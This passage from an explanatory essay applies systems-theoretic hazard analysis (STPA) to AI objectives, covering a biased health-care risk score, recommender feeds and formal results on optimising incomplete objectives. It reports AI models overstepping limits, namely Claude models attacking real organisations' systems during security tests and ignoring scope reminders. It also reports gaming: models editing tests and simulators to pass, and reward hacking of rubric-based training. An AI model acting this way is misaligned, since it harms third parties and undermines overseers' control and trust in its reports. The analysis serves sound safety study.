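Finally, an analyst can only fill in rows for actions that appear on the control structure. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* gives an example from AI companies' published safety frameworks. The public record describes four mechanisms that enforce policy on AI coding agents, including access controls and lists of permitted commands, but it does not identify who writes the policies. An analyst working from those documents alone could fill in all four types of unsafe control action for every mechanism and still have no row for writing a bad policy. The paper adds that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. It describes this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make such judgements open to inspection.

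### Setting the target as a control action

Leveson and Thomas count relationships less direct than pressing a brake as control, including managers assigning priorities, so choosing what a model predicts can count too. *From Silos to Systems* applies the idea to machine learning by treating design decisions as possible unsafe control actions. In one of its cases, a Dutch system for predicting sepsis in premature babies, the data team could select the wrong clinical variables as inputs. In another, a text-to-image generator, developers could set a safety filter's threshold so that harmful images get through. In both cases, the software could then run exactly as built. Choosing a training target is the same kind of design decision, and it has more influence than most because the target determines what counts as a good prediction.

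Thomas's procedure shows that a cost target is unsafe when someone uses the score to allot care and groups with the same medical need have different spending. The audit found both conditions. An insurer that only wants to forecast next year's budget should predict cost, whatever the differences between groups. If spending followed need equally well for everyone, ranking people by cost would do little to disadvantage one group.

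The tables below cover two control actions for the risk score. Every entry links to H-1, the hazard that the programme allocates places using a ranking that departs from medical need. Leveson and Thomas invert each unsafe control action to get a controller constraint. For example, "the brake unit brakes during a normal takeoff" becomes "the brake unit must not brake during a normal takeoff". The first table covers "flag patient for the programme" and assumes that a flag stays on a patient's record until the software removes it.

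| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not provided | F-1: The software does not flag a patient who is sicker than patients it has flagged [H-1] | The software must flag a patient who is sicker than patients it has flagged |
| Provided | F-2: The software flags a patient while sicker patients have no flag and places are scarce [H-1] | The software must not flag a patient while sicker patients have no flag and places are scarce |
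| Too late | F-3: The software flags a newly ill patient after the programme has filled its places [H-1] | The software must flag a newly ill patient while places remain |
| Stopped too soon | F-4: The software removes the flag from a patient whose spending has fallen but who is still as ill [H-1] | The software must keep the flag on a patient who is still as ill, even if spending has fallen |
| Applied too long | F-5: The software keeps the flag on a patient who has recovered while sicker patients wait [H-1] | The software must remove the flag from a patient who has recovered while sicker patients wait |

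The second table covers "set the prediction target", which belongs to the manufacturer's development team.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not provided | T-1: The developer does not set a new target when a health system starts using a spending forecast to allot care [H-1] | The developer must set a new target when a health system starts using a spending forecast to allot care |
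| Provided | T-2: The developer sets cost as the target when spending differs from need between groups [H-1] | The developer must not set cost as the target when spending differs from need between groups |
| Wrong order | T-3: The developer sets the target before comparing the candidates with measures of patients' health [H-1] | The developer must compare the candidates with measures of patients' health before setting the target |
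| Applied too long | T-4: The developer keeps a target after changes in care or billing have weakened its link to need [H-1] | The developer must replace a target once changes in care or billing have weakened its link to need |

F-1 and F-2 describe what happened to patients near the cutoff. The software cannot reliably satisfy the constraints listed beside them, because it ranks patients by forecast cost and has no control action that would change this. The developer has such a control action. An analyst who stopped at the first table would therefore describe the harm correctly but assign the constraints to a controller that cannot reliably satisfy them.

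T-1 can occur without a deliberate decision. If a company built a tool for budgeting and a hospital then used it to choose patients, cost would be the target for care even though nobody had set it. T-3 is easy to prevent, since the audit compared scores with chronic conditions using data that health systems already hold. T-4 matters because a target stays in force until someone changes it, and a system can do more harm the longer it pursues a target that leaves something out. For the brake unit, "too long" is defined by seconds or speed. *From Silos to Systems* found that for AI systems it often depends on the social setting instead, so a developer needs some other sign that a target has been in use too long, such as a widening gap in illness between groups with the same score.

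Each constraint is a mechanical inversion of its entry, so a narrow entry produces a narrow constraint. A developer could obey the constraint from T-2 by replacing cost with the number of hospital visits, which may also depend on who can get to a hospital. Widening the entry to "any target that departs from need" would rule this out, but the resulting constraint would add little to the system-level constraint that the programme must allot places in line with need. A sensible compromise is to keep T-2 as a specific warning and rely on T-3 to test whatever replaces cost.

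### When each action is harmless by itself

The form works best when one command can cause the hazard, as when an aircraft brakes during takeoff, and is harder to apply to a social media feed. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) note in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that every post in a feed may be permissible while the user sees a persistently narrow range of views. They give the hypothetical example of someone who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer might acknowledge the person's distress and offer a plausible interpretation, yet over many sessions the assistant could make other explanations harder to consider. An analyst who filled in the table one recommendation or one answer at a time would mark them all safe.

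The remedy is to include the history in the context. Leveson and Thomas already allow previous actions as part of a context, so the method needs no new category. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) offers a useful starting point, a risk scenario in which the recommender behind a "For You" feed excessively exposes users to videos that describe or show self-harm. "Excessively" is the word that needs work. Let aᵢ equal 1 if recommendation i is such a video and 0 if it is not, and let

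S = the sum of aᵢ over everything the feed has shown this user in the past seven days.

An entry could then read "the recommender shows a teenager another self-harm video when S has reached N", linked to the hazard that teenagers receive a concentrated stream of such material. The analyst still judges one action at a time, but in a context that covers a week, so a video that was acceptable on Monday can be unsafe on Thursday.

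Choosing N takes evidence and judgement. Leveson and Thomas leave similar blanks in the brake example, where the permitted delay after touchdown is "TBD seconds", but engineers can work that out by calculating a stopping distance, and there is no equivalent calculation for a teenager's tolerance. Li and colleagues cite research in which the link between social media use and momentary wellbeing was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest. A limit based on the average teenager could therefore be far too generous for a vulnerable one.

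Other harms build up across people. If the risk score passes over one patient, a reviewer with that patient's file may see nothing wrong, because the disparity only appears in a comparison of many patients. The context then has to describe a population:

F-6: The software applies a single cutoff to all patients when patients at that cutoff are sicker in one group than in another [H-1].

The audit found such a gap at the threshold for automatic referral. The comparison has to be between groups because an average over all patients would have hidden the difference. Li and colleagues make the same point about averages in general, but caution that badly designed subgroup analyses produce unreliable findings.

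Wider contexts create a practical problem because, as *An STPA Primer* explains, a controller can act safely only if it can tell safe contexts from unsafe ones. A recommender that keeps no history has no access to S, and software that scores patients one at a time has no information on how ill each group is at the cutoff. The analyst has to either arrange for the controller to get this information or assign the constraint to a controller that can get it, which for F-6 would be the development team or the programme managers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found a similar gap in the published arrangements for AI coding agents, where reviewers assess each change to the code but no one assesses the combined effect of the changes on security. More careful reviews would not help much, because each review covers a single change.

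Collecting the information can also do harm. To limit a teenager's exposure to self-harm videos, a platform has to record who has watched them. Li and colleagues list growing personal profiles among the harms that accumulate. An analyst who adds a history to the context should therefore check whether keeping that history creates another hazard.

Analysts can also easily write such entries too broadly. STPA is a worst-case method, so an analyst does not have to prove that repeated reassurance has harmed anyone before listing it. But "the assistant reassures a user who has often asked for reassurance" would also rule out conversations that help. Li and colleagues point to studies in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions, and they ask assessors to specify an adverse outcome before calling a change harmful. In an STPA entry, the linked hazard identifies that outcome.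 A better version might be "the assistant reassures a user again when that user has stopped consulting anyone else", although an assistant usually cannot observe this directly.

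## Tracing an unsafe action back to the objective

In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst writes loss scenarios to explain dangerous actions such as "the software does not flag a patient who is sicker than patients it has flagged." Leveson and Thomas divide these scenarios into those in which a controller takes an unsafe control action and those in which the controller acts safely but something goes wrong afterwards.

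### Why a controller acts unsafely

The analyst picks one unsafe control action and works backwards from it. Leveson and Thomas give four general causes. The table has an example of each for the aircraft's brake unit, next to an invented one for the health-care risk score.

| Cause | Brake unit | Risk score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller failure | The unit loses power during landing | A server fault halts the scoring run |
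| Inadequate control algorithm | The unit assumes that an earlier brake command worked, so it does not send another | The software ranks patients by forecast cost |
| Unsafe input from another controller | The crew switches the unit off when the aircraft needs anti-skid braking | Programme managers raise the referral threshold while places are still free |
| Inadequate process model | Wheel speed reads zero for a moment, so the unit treats the aircraft as stopped | A patient's latest claims have not arrived, so the software treats the patient as healthy |

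A process model can be wrong because the feedback is wrong, late or missing, because the controller misreads or ignores it, or because nobody designed that feedback into the system. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to stop at "flawed process model", since engineers can't design a safeguard until they know why the model is flawed. Suppose the brake unit treats a landed aircraft as still flying because no touchdown signal has arrived. The wheels may be sliding on a wet runway, a filter may be delaying the wheel-speed reading, or a sensor may have failed, and each cause needs a different repair.

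They also warn against listing single factors, such as "loss of power", instead of writing scenarios. Such a list is close to an FMEA, and it hides how several factors combine.

### When a safe command goes wrong

A command works only if it reaches the process and the process responds. The brake unit may send the right command and still not slow the aircraft, because of a wiring error, a slow actuator or a wet runway. A delay can also make a harmless command lethal. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who set a mechanical lock to keep the bomb bay door open while he worked in its path. People in the cockpit then commanded the door to close. It stayed open until the worker released the lock several hours later, then closed and killed him.

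With the risk score, the software might flag the right patient but send the referral to a doctor who has left the practice. Or the patient might get a place but be unable to take time off work to use it.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* sorts scenarios slightly differently, by where in the control loop things first went wrong. The controller may act unsafely on correct feedback or on bad feedback, a correct command may not get through, or the process may not respond to it as expected. A wrong objective belongs in the first group, unsafe actions on correct feedback. For example, better claims data would not have stopped the risk score from ranking patients by cost.

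### Where the objective enters

In the handbook's scheme, the objective is part of the control algorithm. Leveson and Thomas list three ways an algorithm can be inadequate: programmers implement the specified rule badly, "the specified control algorithm is flawed", or the rule becomes inadequate over time. The risk score's rule was to rank patients by forecast cost, and the software followed it, so the flaw was in the specification. The handbook gives a human equivalent, in which a crew leaves a faulty brake unit switched on because the operating procedures don't include switching it off.

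A full scenario for F-1, the entry about the patient whom the software does not flag, might read:

> A health system uses the score to choose patients for extra care. The manufacturer specified that the software rank patients by forecast cost. A patient with five chronic conditions has had trouble getting to appointments, so their forecast cost is lower than that of a patient with four. The software does not flag the sicker patient [F-1], and the healthier one gets the last open place [H-1].

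An adequate objective can also become inadequate over time. Suppose that spending tracked need well when the manufacturer chose it as the label, but insurers later raised the charge for seeing a specialist. Patients who couldn't afford the charge would go less often, so their spending would fall while they stayed just as ill. The software would then rank them lower, although nobody had changed it. An analyst who examined the objective only at launch would miss this, so T-4, the entry about keeping a target too long, needs its own scenario.

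The same flaw can also be classed as unsafe input from another controller, since someone gave the software its objective. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) takes this view of an automatic emergency braking system for cars. The system is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The paper extends the control structure to cover development, where a developer designs the reward, including penalties for collisions, and passes it on to the training stage. It lists "incomplete reward function design" as an unsafe control action by the developer, which can later make the trained system send the wrong braking signals. Including the developer lets an analyst go beyond finding a flawed algorithm in the car and ask why the developer left something out of the reward.

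### A rule that nobody wrote down

An engineer can read the brake unit's algorithm and look for cases it doesn't handle. The developers of a trained model choose its objective and data, but training turns these into a large set of numerical weights that no one can read as a list of rules. The analyst therefore tends to examine the objective as a substitute for those rules.

Objectives are often short, which helps when tracing an unsafe action back to them. "Predict next year's total medical spending" fits on one line, and someone who knows health care could probably list what it leaves out. But outsiders rarely get to see the objective. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that without access to an algorithm's training data, objective and prediction method, researchers can only guess at how a disparity arises.

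A more serious problem is that the objective describes what training rewarded, which may differ from what the model learned. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* notes that AI is both a process that people control and a controller itself. During training, the model is the process and the developers are its controllers. If they set a sound objective and the model learns something else, they have given a safe command to a process that did not respond as expected.

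### Wrong objectives, wrong beliefs and wrongly learned goals

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts machine learning accidents by where the design process went wrong. If the designer specifies the wrong objective, harm follows "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In other accidents, the objective is correct and the system would behave well if it had perfect beliefs, but it has learned from too little or badly chosen data. The paper also describes an intermediate case, in which the designer can recognise good behaviour but can't practically check it often, so the system extrapolates from a few examples.

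Their running example is a robot that cleans an office. It should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Suppose that it puts a phone in the bin. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Wrong objective.** The developers rewarded the robot for every item it cleared, and nothing in the reward protected people's belongings.
- **Wrong belief.** The reward penalised binning belongings, but the robot's camera is poor and it classified the phone as a wrapper.
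- **Wrongly learned goal.** The reward penalised binning belongings, and the robot classified the phone correctly. In the training offices, though, every small object on the floor was rubbish, so "clear small objects from the floor" earned as much reward as the rule the developers had in mind.

The wrongly learned goal doesn't fit neatly into the 2016 scheme. It comes from unrepresentative training data, but the system would damage the phone even if everything it believed about the phone were correct.

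A formula makes the differences exact. Suppose the robot chooses the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σₛ b(s) G(a, s),

where s is a possible state of the world, such as "this object is a phone", b(s) is the probability the robot gives to that state, and G(a, s) is how strongly its learned goal favours the action in that state. Let R(a, s) be the reward the developers set and U(a, s) what people want. With a wrong objective, G matches R but R departs from U. With a wrong belief, b departs from the facts. With a wrongly learned goal, G departs from R.

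Real models do not store b and G in separate places where an analyst could read them. Many combinations of the two also produce the same action, so an analyst who sees the robot put the phone in the bin can't tell which one is at fault. The analyst has to change the information the robot receives and see whether it acts differently.

### Three diagnostic questions

An analyst can turn these distinctions into a procedure, applied to one controller at a time:

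1. Would the harm persist if every part met its specification perfectly? If not, the cause is a broken part.
2. Would it persist if the controller had perfect information? If not, the cause is a wrong belief, and the analyst should look for missing or misleading feedback.
3. Did the system learn the objective it was given? If not, the cause is a wrongly learned goal. If it did, the objective is wrong.

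When the question is whether a part is broken, a trained model counts as meeting its specification if it runs as trained. Otherwise, every wrongly learned goal would count as a broken part.

Perfect parts would not have prevented the harm from the risk score, because the software ran as specified. Perfect information would not have prevented it either, because the software would have used fuller medical records only to forecast cost, and even with a perfect cost forecast, Black patients would still be sicker than White patients with the same score. The model also learned its objective, as its calibration on cost showed. The procedure therefore traces the harm to a wrong objective.

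Obermeyer and colleagues also ran an experiment that supports this diagnosis more directly. They trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up. All three did reasonably well even on outcomes they had not been trained to predict. Patients the cost model ranked at or above the 97th percentile accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-condition model. The Black share of the top-ranked group differed far more, at 14.1% under the cost label and 26.7% under the chronic-condition label, and only the label can explain this difference because the training method was the same.

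A broken part is at fault when, for example, an aircraft lands and fails to slow down because a hydraulic pump has failed. In this case, the brake unit sent the right command, and a working pump would have carried it out.

Missing feedback explains another of the Leveson and Thomas cases. Thrust reversers help an aircraft slow down after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so software blocked them until it detected a landing, partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they were spinning. When one aircraft landed on a very wet runway, its wheels slid across the water and the software did not detect the landing. It kept the reversers blocked, and the aircraft overran the runway and hit a small hill. Perfect parts would not have prevented this, since wheels do slide on water and the software applied its rule correctly. With perfect information, the software would have registered that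 the aircraft was on the ground and released the reversers.

The robot that classifies the phone correctly but bins it anyway has learned the wrong goal. It runs as trained and has the information it needs, but its goal is not the one the developers rewarded.

The diagnosis can change when the analyst looks at a different controller. The risk score's software had a wrong objective, but the team that developed it apparently had a wrong belief about spending and illness, which better feedback might have corrected. If the team had knowingly chosen cost as the software's objective to save money, the team's own objective would have been the problem. It makes sense to start with the software and work up the control structure, repeating the questions for each controller that shaped the objective.

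### When causes combine

Each question asks whether the harm would remain after one repair. This works poorly when the harm has several causes. If two causes are both necessary, repairing either prevents the harm, so an analyst who stops at the first "no" never reaches the other. But repairing one cause changes nothing if the other is enough to produce the harm alone. For example, a very ill patient might have missing recent claims and also spend little on care. Restoring the claims would still leave the patient below the cutoff, so the analyst might dismiss the missing data, even though it could exclude other patients. It is safer to record each fault, assume it is repaired, and continue with the remaining questions.

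In 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, so an investigator looking for a broken part would find one straight away.

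That explanation leaves out the models' behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately enabled internet access for its own tests of one of these models, Claude Mythos 5, so there was no isolation to fail. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) treats the security of the test environment and the alignment of the model (whether it reliably acts as people intend) as separate contributors to the incident, and says the environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

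Anthropic at first favoured a wrong belief as the explanation for its own incidents, since the models regularly described the real internet as a simulation. It later tested this on Mythos 5 by replaying the transcript from chosen points with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to an attack, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in 88% when it was shown signs that the internet was real. It took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays either way, so a wrong belief can't be the whole explanation.

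The model's beliefs still had some effect. When one line stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Claude Opus 4.7, a different model, had correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It was much less likely to proceed when it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so missing information seems to explain more in its case.

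A model's statements about its beliefs are weak evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Altering the evidence and observing what the model does is a better test, but still an imperfect one. Anthropic cautions that its replays start partway through a transcript, so the model may just be continuing harmful behaviour that is already there.

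The instructions were also incomplete, because none of them specified which systems the exercise covered. Anthropic tried adding a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. Without the reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A complete instruction would probably have helped, but the model's drift away from an instruction within three turns is a separate problem.

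That problem may be a wrongly learned goal. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, so the term would here mean a goal without the limits people intended. It is unclear whether training rewarded such a goal. The company found biased reasoning in training transcripts, but it did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests training did not directly encourage it. Anthropic found no single root cause and is still removing training environments that reward misaligned behaviour. If one of those environments turned out to be responsible, the diagnosis would instead be a wrong objective, set by the people who built the environment.

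### When people dispute the specification

The procedure assumes that everyone knows what the specification is. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the risk score's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its training label was cost. An analyst who takes the stated goal as the specification could say that the software never met it, and would then answer the first question with "broken part". It is more useful to treat the specification as whatever the engineers built to, and to judge the harm against the list of losses. The mismatch between goal and label then counts as a wrong objective, and the repair is to change the label. This definition of the specification is a convention, so the analyst should write it down.

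The distinction between a belief and a rule is also partly a matter of convention. One engineer might say that the thrust-reverser software had a wrong belief about where the aircraft was, while another might say that its rule for recognising a landing was flawed. Leveson and Thomas treat updating the process model as one of the control algorithm's functions, so the handbook would allow either description. It's worth writing both scenarios because they could lead to different repairs, such as an extra sensor or a rule that lets the pilots override the software.

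The three questions cannot settle a dispute about what the system is for, because the answer depends on whose losses are on the list. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost as the objective reasonable in one respect, because the care programme exists partly to reduce spending. An insurer could accept every finding in the audit and still maintain that the objective was right.

Evidence can still narrow the disagreement. Obermeyer and colleagues report that care management programmes mainly prevent medical crises that lead to very expensive care, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. An insurer that wanted to save money would therefore have had reason to predict avoidable cost, which makes total cost a doubtful choice even for that purpose.

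## Why harm grows as an incomplete objective is optimised

An objective that leaves out something people value can do good at first. It may become harmful only after a system has pursued it for some time or become good at pursuing it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this pattern mathematically. In the model, a person values several things that all draw on the same limited resources, but the objective rewards only some of them.

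### An objective that helps, then harms

Suppose a person values two things and has 10 units of resources to divide between them, so their amounts, x and y, satisfy x + y = 10. The person's overall value is ln x + ln y. The logarithms mean that each extra unit of either thing adds less value than the last, and that running out of either is disastrous. The AI system's objective rewards only x, and the system starts with x = 2 and y = 8.

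| State (x, y) | Score on the objective | Overall value | Worth of a little more x (1/x) | Worth of a little more y (1/y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 8) | 2 | 2.77 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 3.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 2.77 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| (9, 1) | 9 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| (9.99, 0.01) | 9.99 | −2.30 | 0.10 | 100 |

Until x reaches 5, the person gains more from the extra x than they lose in y. After that, each further transfer loses them more than it gains, and beyond (8, 2) they are worse off than at the start. Adding the last 0.99 units of x destroys about ten times as much value as adding the first three created, but someone who watched only x would see improvement throughout.

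In STPA terms, rewarding x is an unsafe control action of the "held too long" type. An entry could read "the designer keeps rewarding x after a little more y has become worth more than a little more x". T-4, the risk-score entry about keeping a target too long, concerned changes in care or billing outside the system. Here nothing outside has changed, and the target becomes unsafe because the system succeeds at increasing x. An analyst who looked only for outside changes would miss this.

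### When value falls without limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow for any number of attributes, their word for the things the person values. More of any attribute is better, but increasing one uses resources. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The objective rewards some attributes and omits at least one.

The first proof shows that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted attribute a little further, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one and score higher. This result doesn't show that the final state is bad, because the lowest values may be tolerable.

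Let U(s) be the value of a state s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 express the limit on resources. The paper's main theorem shows that, under two conditions, continued optimisation eventually pushes value down to any level u or below, however low u is and whichever attributes the objective rewards. The first condition is that for every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, any large enough change to the world either exceeds the resource limit or brings value below u. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

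The proof starts with the feasible states worth at least u. This set is compact, so one of them scores highest on the objective. If an omitted attribute is above its minimum in that state, the system can reduce it slightly and increase a rewarded one. The new state scores higher on the objective than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A system that keeps raising its score therefore has to leave the set of states worth at least u.

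Changing the person's value to 2x + y shows why the theorem needs compactness. Each unit moved from y to x now adds two to value and subtracts one, so optimising x alone raises value from 12 at (2, 8) to 20 at (10, 0). If y could go below zero, the gains would continue without limit, so the set of good, feasible states would be unbounded and therefore not compact. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a reply to the theorem by the philosopher Neth, gives a similar example.

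The harm depends just as much on the floor, the lowest level y can reach. With the original logarithmic value, if a rule keeps y from dropping below 3, the system stops at (7, 3), where the value is 3.04, still better than at the start. With a floor of 0.01, the final value is −2.30, and it falls without limit as the floor approaches zero. The theorem also depends on competition for resources. If x and y rose together, or if resources were unlimited, the system could raise x without taking anything from y.

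Neth objects that the compactness condition is too weak to establish that harm will occur, since real floors may be high enough to prevent it. Neth also finds it too strong, because it rules out any scale of value with a worst possible level, and optimising the wrong thing can do harm on such a scale too. For example, if you compress the person's values into a range between 0 and 1 without changing their order, the system still ends up in the same poor state.

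I think a weaker claim holds despite both objections: if every best state has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum, a system that fully optimises the objective cannot settle in any of those states.

Neither result gives timing, so the harm could take a week or a century to appear. Value also may not rise before it falls; starting from (6, 4), it would decline immediately. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the opposite case, an objective that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. Such an objective still ranks every outcome correctly, so optimising it harder does no harm.

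### Naming every attribute is not enough

Adding the missing attributes to the objective can fail to prevent harm if the objective weighs the attributes wrongly, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In the worked example, the objective 9 ln x + ln y rewards both x and y, but its best state is (9, 1), which leaves the person worse off than at the start.

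In Cross and colleagues' example, an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that reward both would still lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. In general, such an objective can lead to any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, including the state people like least. The proof shows that these objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Still, adding patients' health to the health-care risk score's cost target would not be enough to make the score safe, because the result would depend on how the target weighted health against cost.

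### Two remedies and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In one, the objective refers to the full state of the world, and the system may pursue the rewarded attributes only while it keeps all the others at their starting levels. Any gain on the objective is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. This constraint can also block improvements. In the worked example, holding y at 8 leaves no resources for raising x, so the person forgoes the improvement from 2.77 to 3.22. The system also has to protect attributes that nobody thought to mention, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

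The other remedy is to update the objective over time. At regular intervals, the person observes the state and then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the system off. This is a feedback loop in which the person is the controller, setting the objective is the control action, and the observed state is the feedback. The person's control algorithm is to reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

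sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly the value gained per unit of resources spent on that attribute. In the worked example, the sensitivities are 1/x and 1/y. The person rewards x at (2, 8) and switches the system off at (5, 5), where the two are equal and value is at its highest.

The loop works only under certain assumptions. One is that the system wastes no resources, so it reduces y only as far as the gain in x requires. Otherwise, it could give up a huge amount of y for a trivial gain in x, and the only way to guarantee no loss would be to switch it off immediately.

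The state must also change slowly relative to the checks. A person who checks after every unit of movement can stop at (5, 5), but one who checks after seven units first looks at (9, 1), after the harm has happened. The system must not interfere with the updates, and the person must observe the omitted attributes. In the risk-score control structure, no controller received measures of health at each score, so even frequent reviews of the available figures could have left the cost target in place.

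Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in the model, but it requires the assumptions behind both.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what happens when a highly capable agent pursues an objective that its designer fixed in advance. They study "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer could use one to reward an agent for curing it.

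They define catastrophe using two baselines. The higher one is the best expected value an agent can achieve without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The lower one is the value that results when a highly capable agent optimises an arbitrary objective, and might rearrange the world to achieve it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the two.

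The main theorem gives the minimum information that an objective must contain about the designer's preferences for the agent to stay above the threshold:

I ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here I is the information in bits, and p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The safety threshold sets one distribution and the lower baseline sets the other. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because the designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective has to identify many safe alternatives.

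Some invented numbers illustrate the scale. If the threshold is 0.5 and the figure for the lower baseline is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which might be feasible. Marklund and colleagues get far larger amounts by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. How alarming the theorem is therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the theorem does not establish.

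The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and optimises fully, that the designer's preferences are independent of what the agent can bring about, and that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. The last assumption is unrealistic, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a value. They argue that the amount of information required may still be prohibitive, but their argument relies on a special case in which outcomes in the same group are equally attainable.

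Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The risk of a catastrophic blackout rises while both measures look good. A designer could rule out this trick, but they argue that there are too many others to list in advance.

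They also prove a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law". Even with very little information about the designer's preferences, some objective can improve on the higher baseline if the agent optimises it only to a limited degree, provided that some of the initially equivalent policies turn out better than others. Stopping at (5, 5) in the worked example illustrates the same idea.

### Measurements from trained models

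Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured it in Qwen3-8B, a small language model they trained to answer medical questions. An AI judge marked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria, and the model's reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one from a different model family graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark of 1,000 prompts, with rubrics written by physicians.

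The training judge's and stronger judge's scores both rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The scores would not have diverged this way if the stronger judge had simply been too harsh by a constant amount. Its errors could have changed as the model changed, but Yang and colleagues also found that the answers had become more uniform and template-like.

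This decline could come from a judge that misapplies the rubric or from a rubric that leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by training the same model with a weak judge and with a strong one. With the weak judge, performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, performance kept improving until the end of training.

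However, a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubric. Three leading AI models compared answers from before and after training with that judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

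About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something in the answer, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. This fits the incomplete-objective model well, since each addition to an answer takes more of the reader's time. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that the evidence for this explanation is correlational, that AI models did the judging, and that each configuration had only one training run.

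Models do not always exploit a flawed reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the code that tested their answers, so a model could pass by changing the test. Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and the others improved at the puzzles. But when the researchers first trained models on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, several that had not cheated before learned to, including one that cheated in 96% of its final answers. An analyst therefore can't predict exploitation from the objective alone, because a model's earlier training matters too.

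### What to look for first

A list of everything an objective omits could be endless. In the model, the system will use up valued things that compete with the rewarded one for a limited resource, so it makes sense to start with those. To find them, the analyst can write down what the objective rewards, identify the resources this consumes, and ask what else depends on those resources.

| System | What the objective rewards | Limited resource | What may lose out |
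| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health-care risk score | Finding patients who will cost the most | Places in the programme | Very ill patients who spend little |
| Content feed | Advertising revenue and engagement | Users' attention and space on the screen | Diversity of content and community wellbeing |
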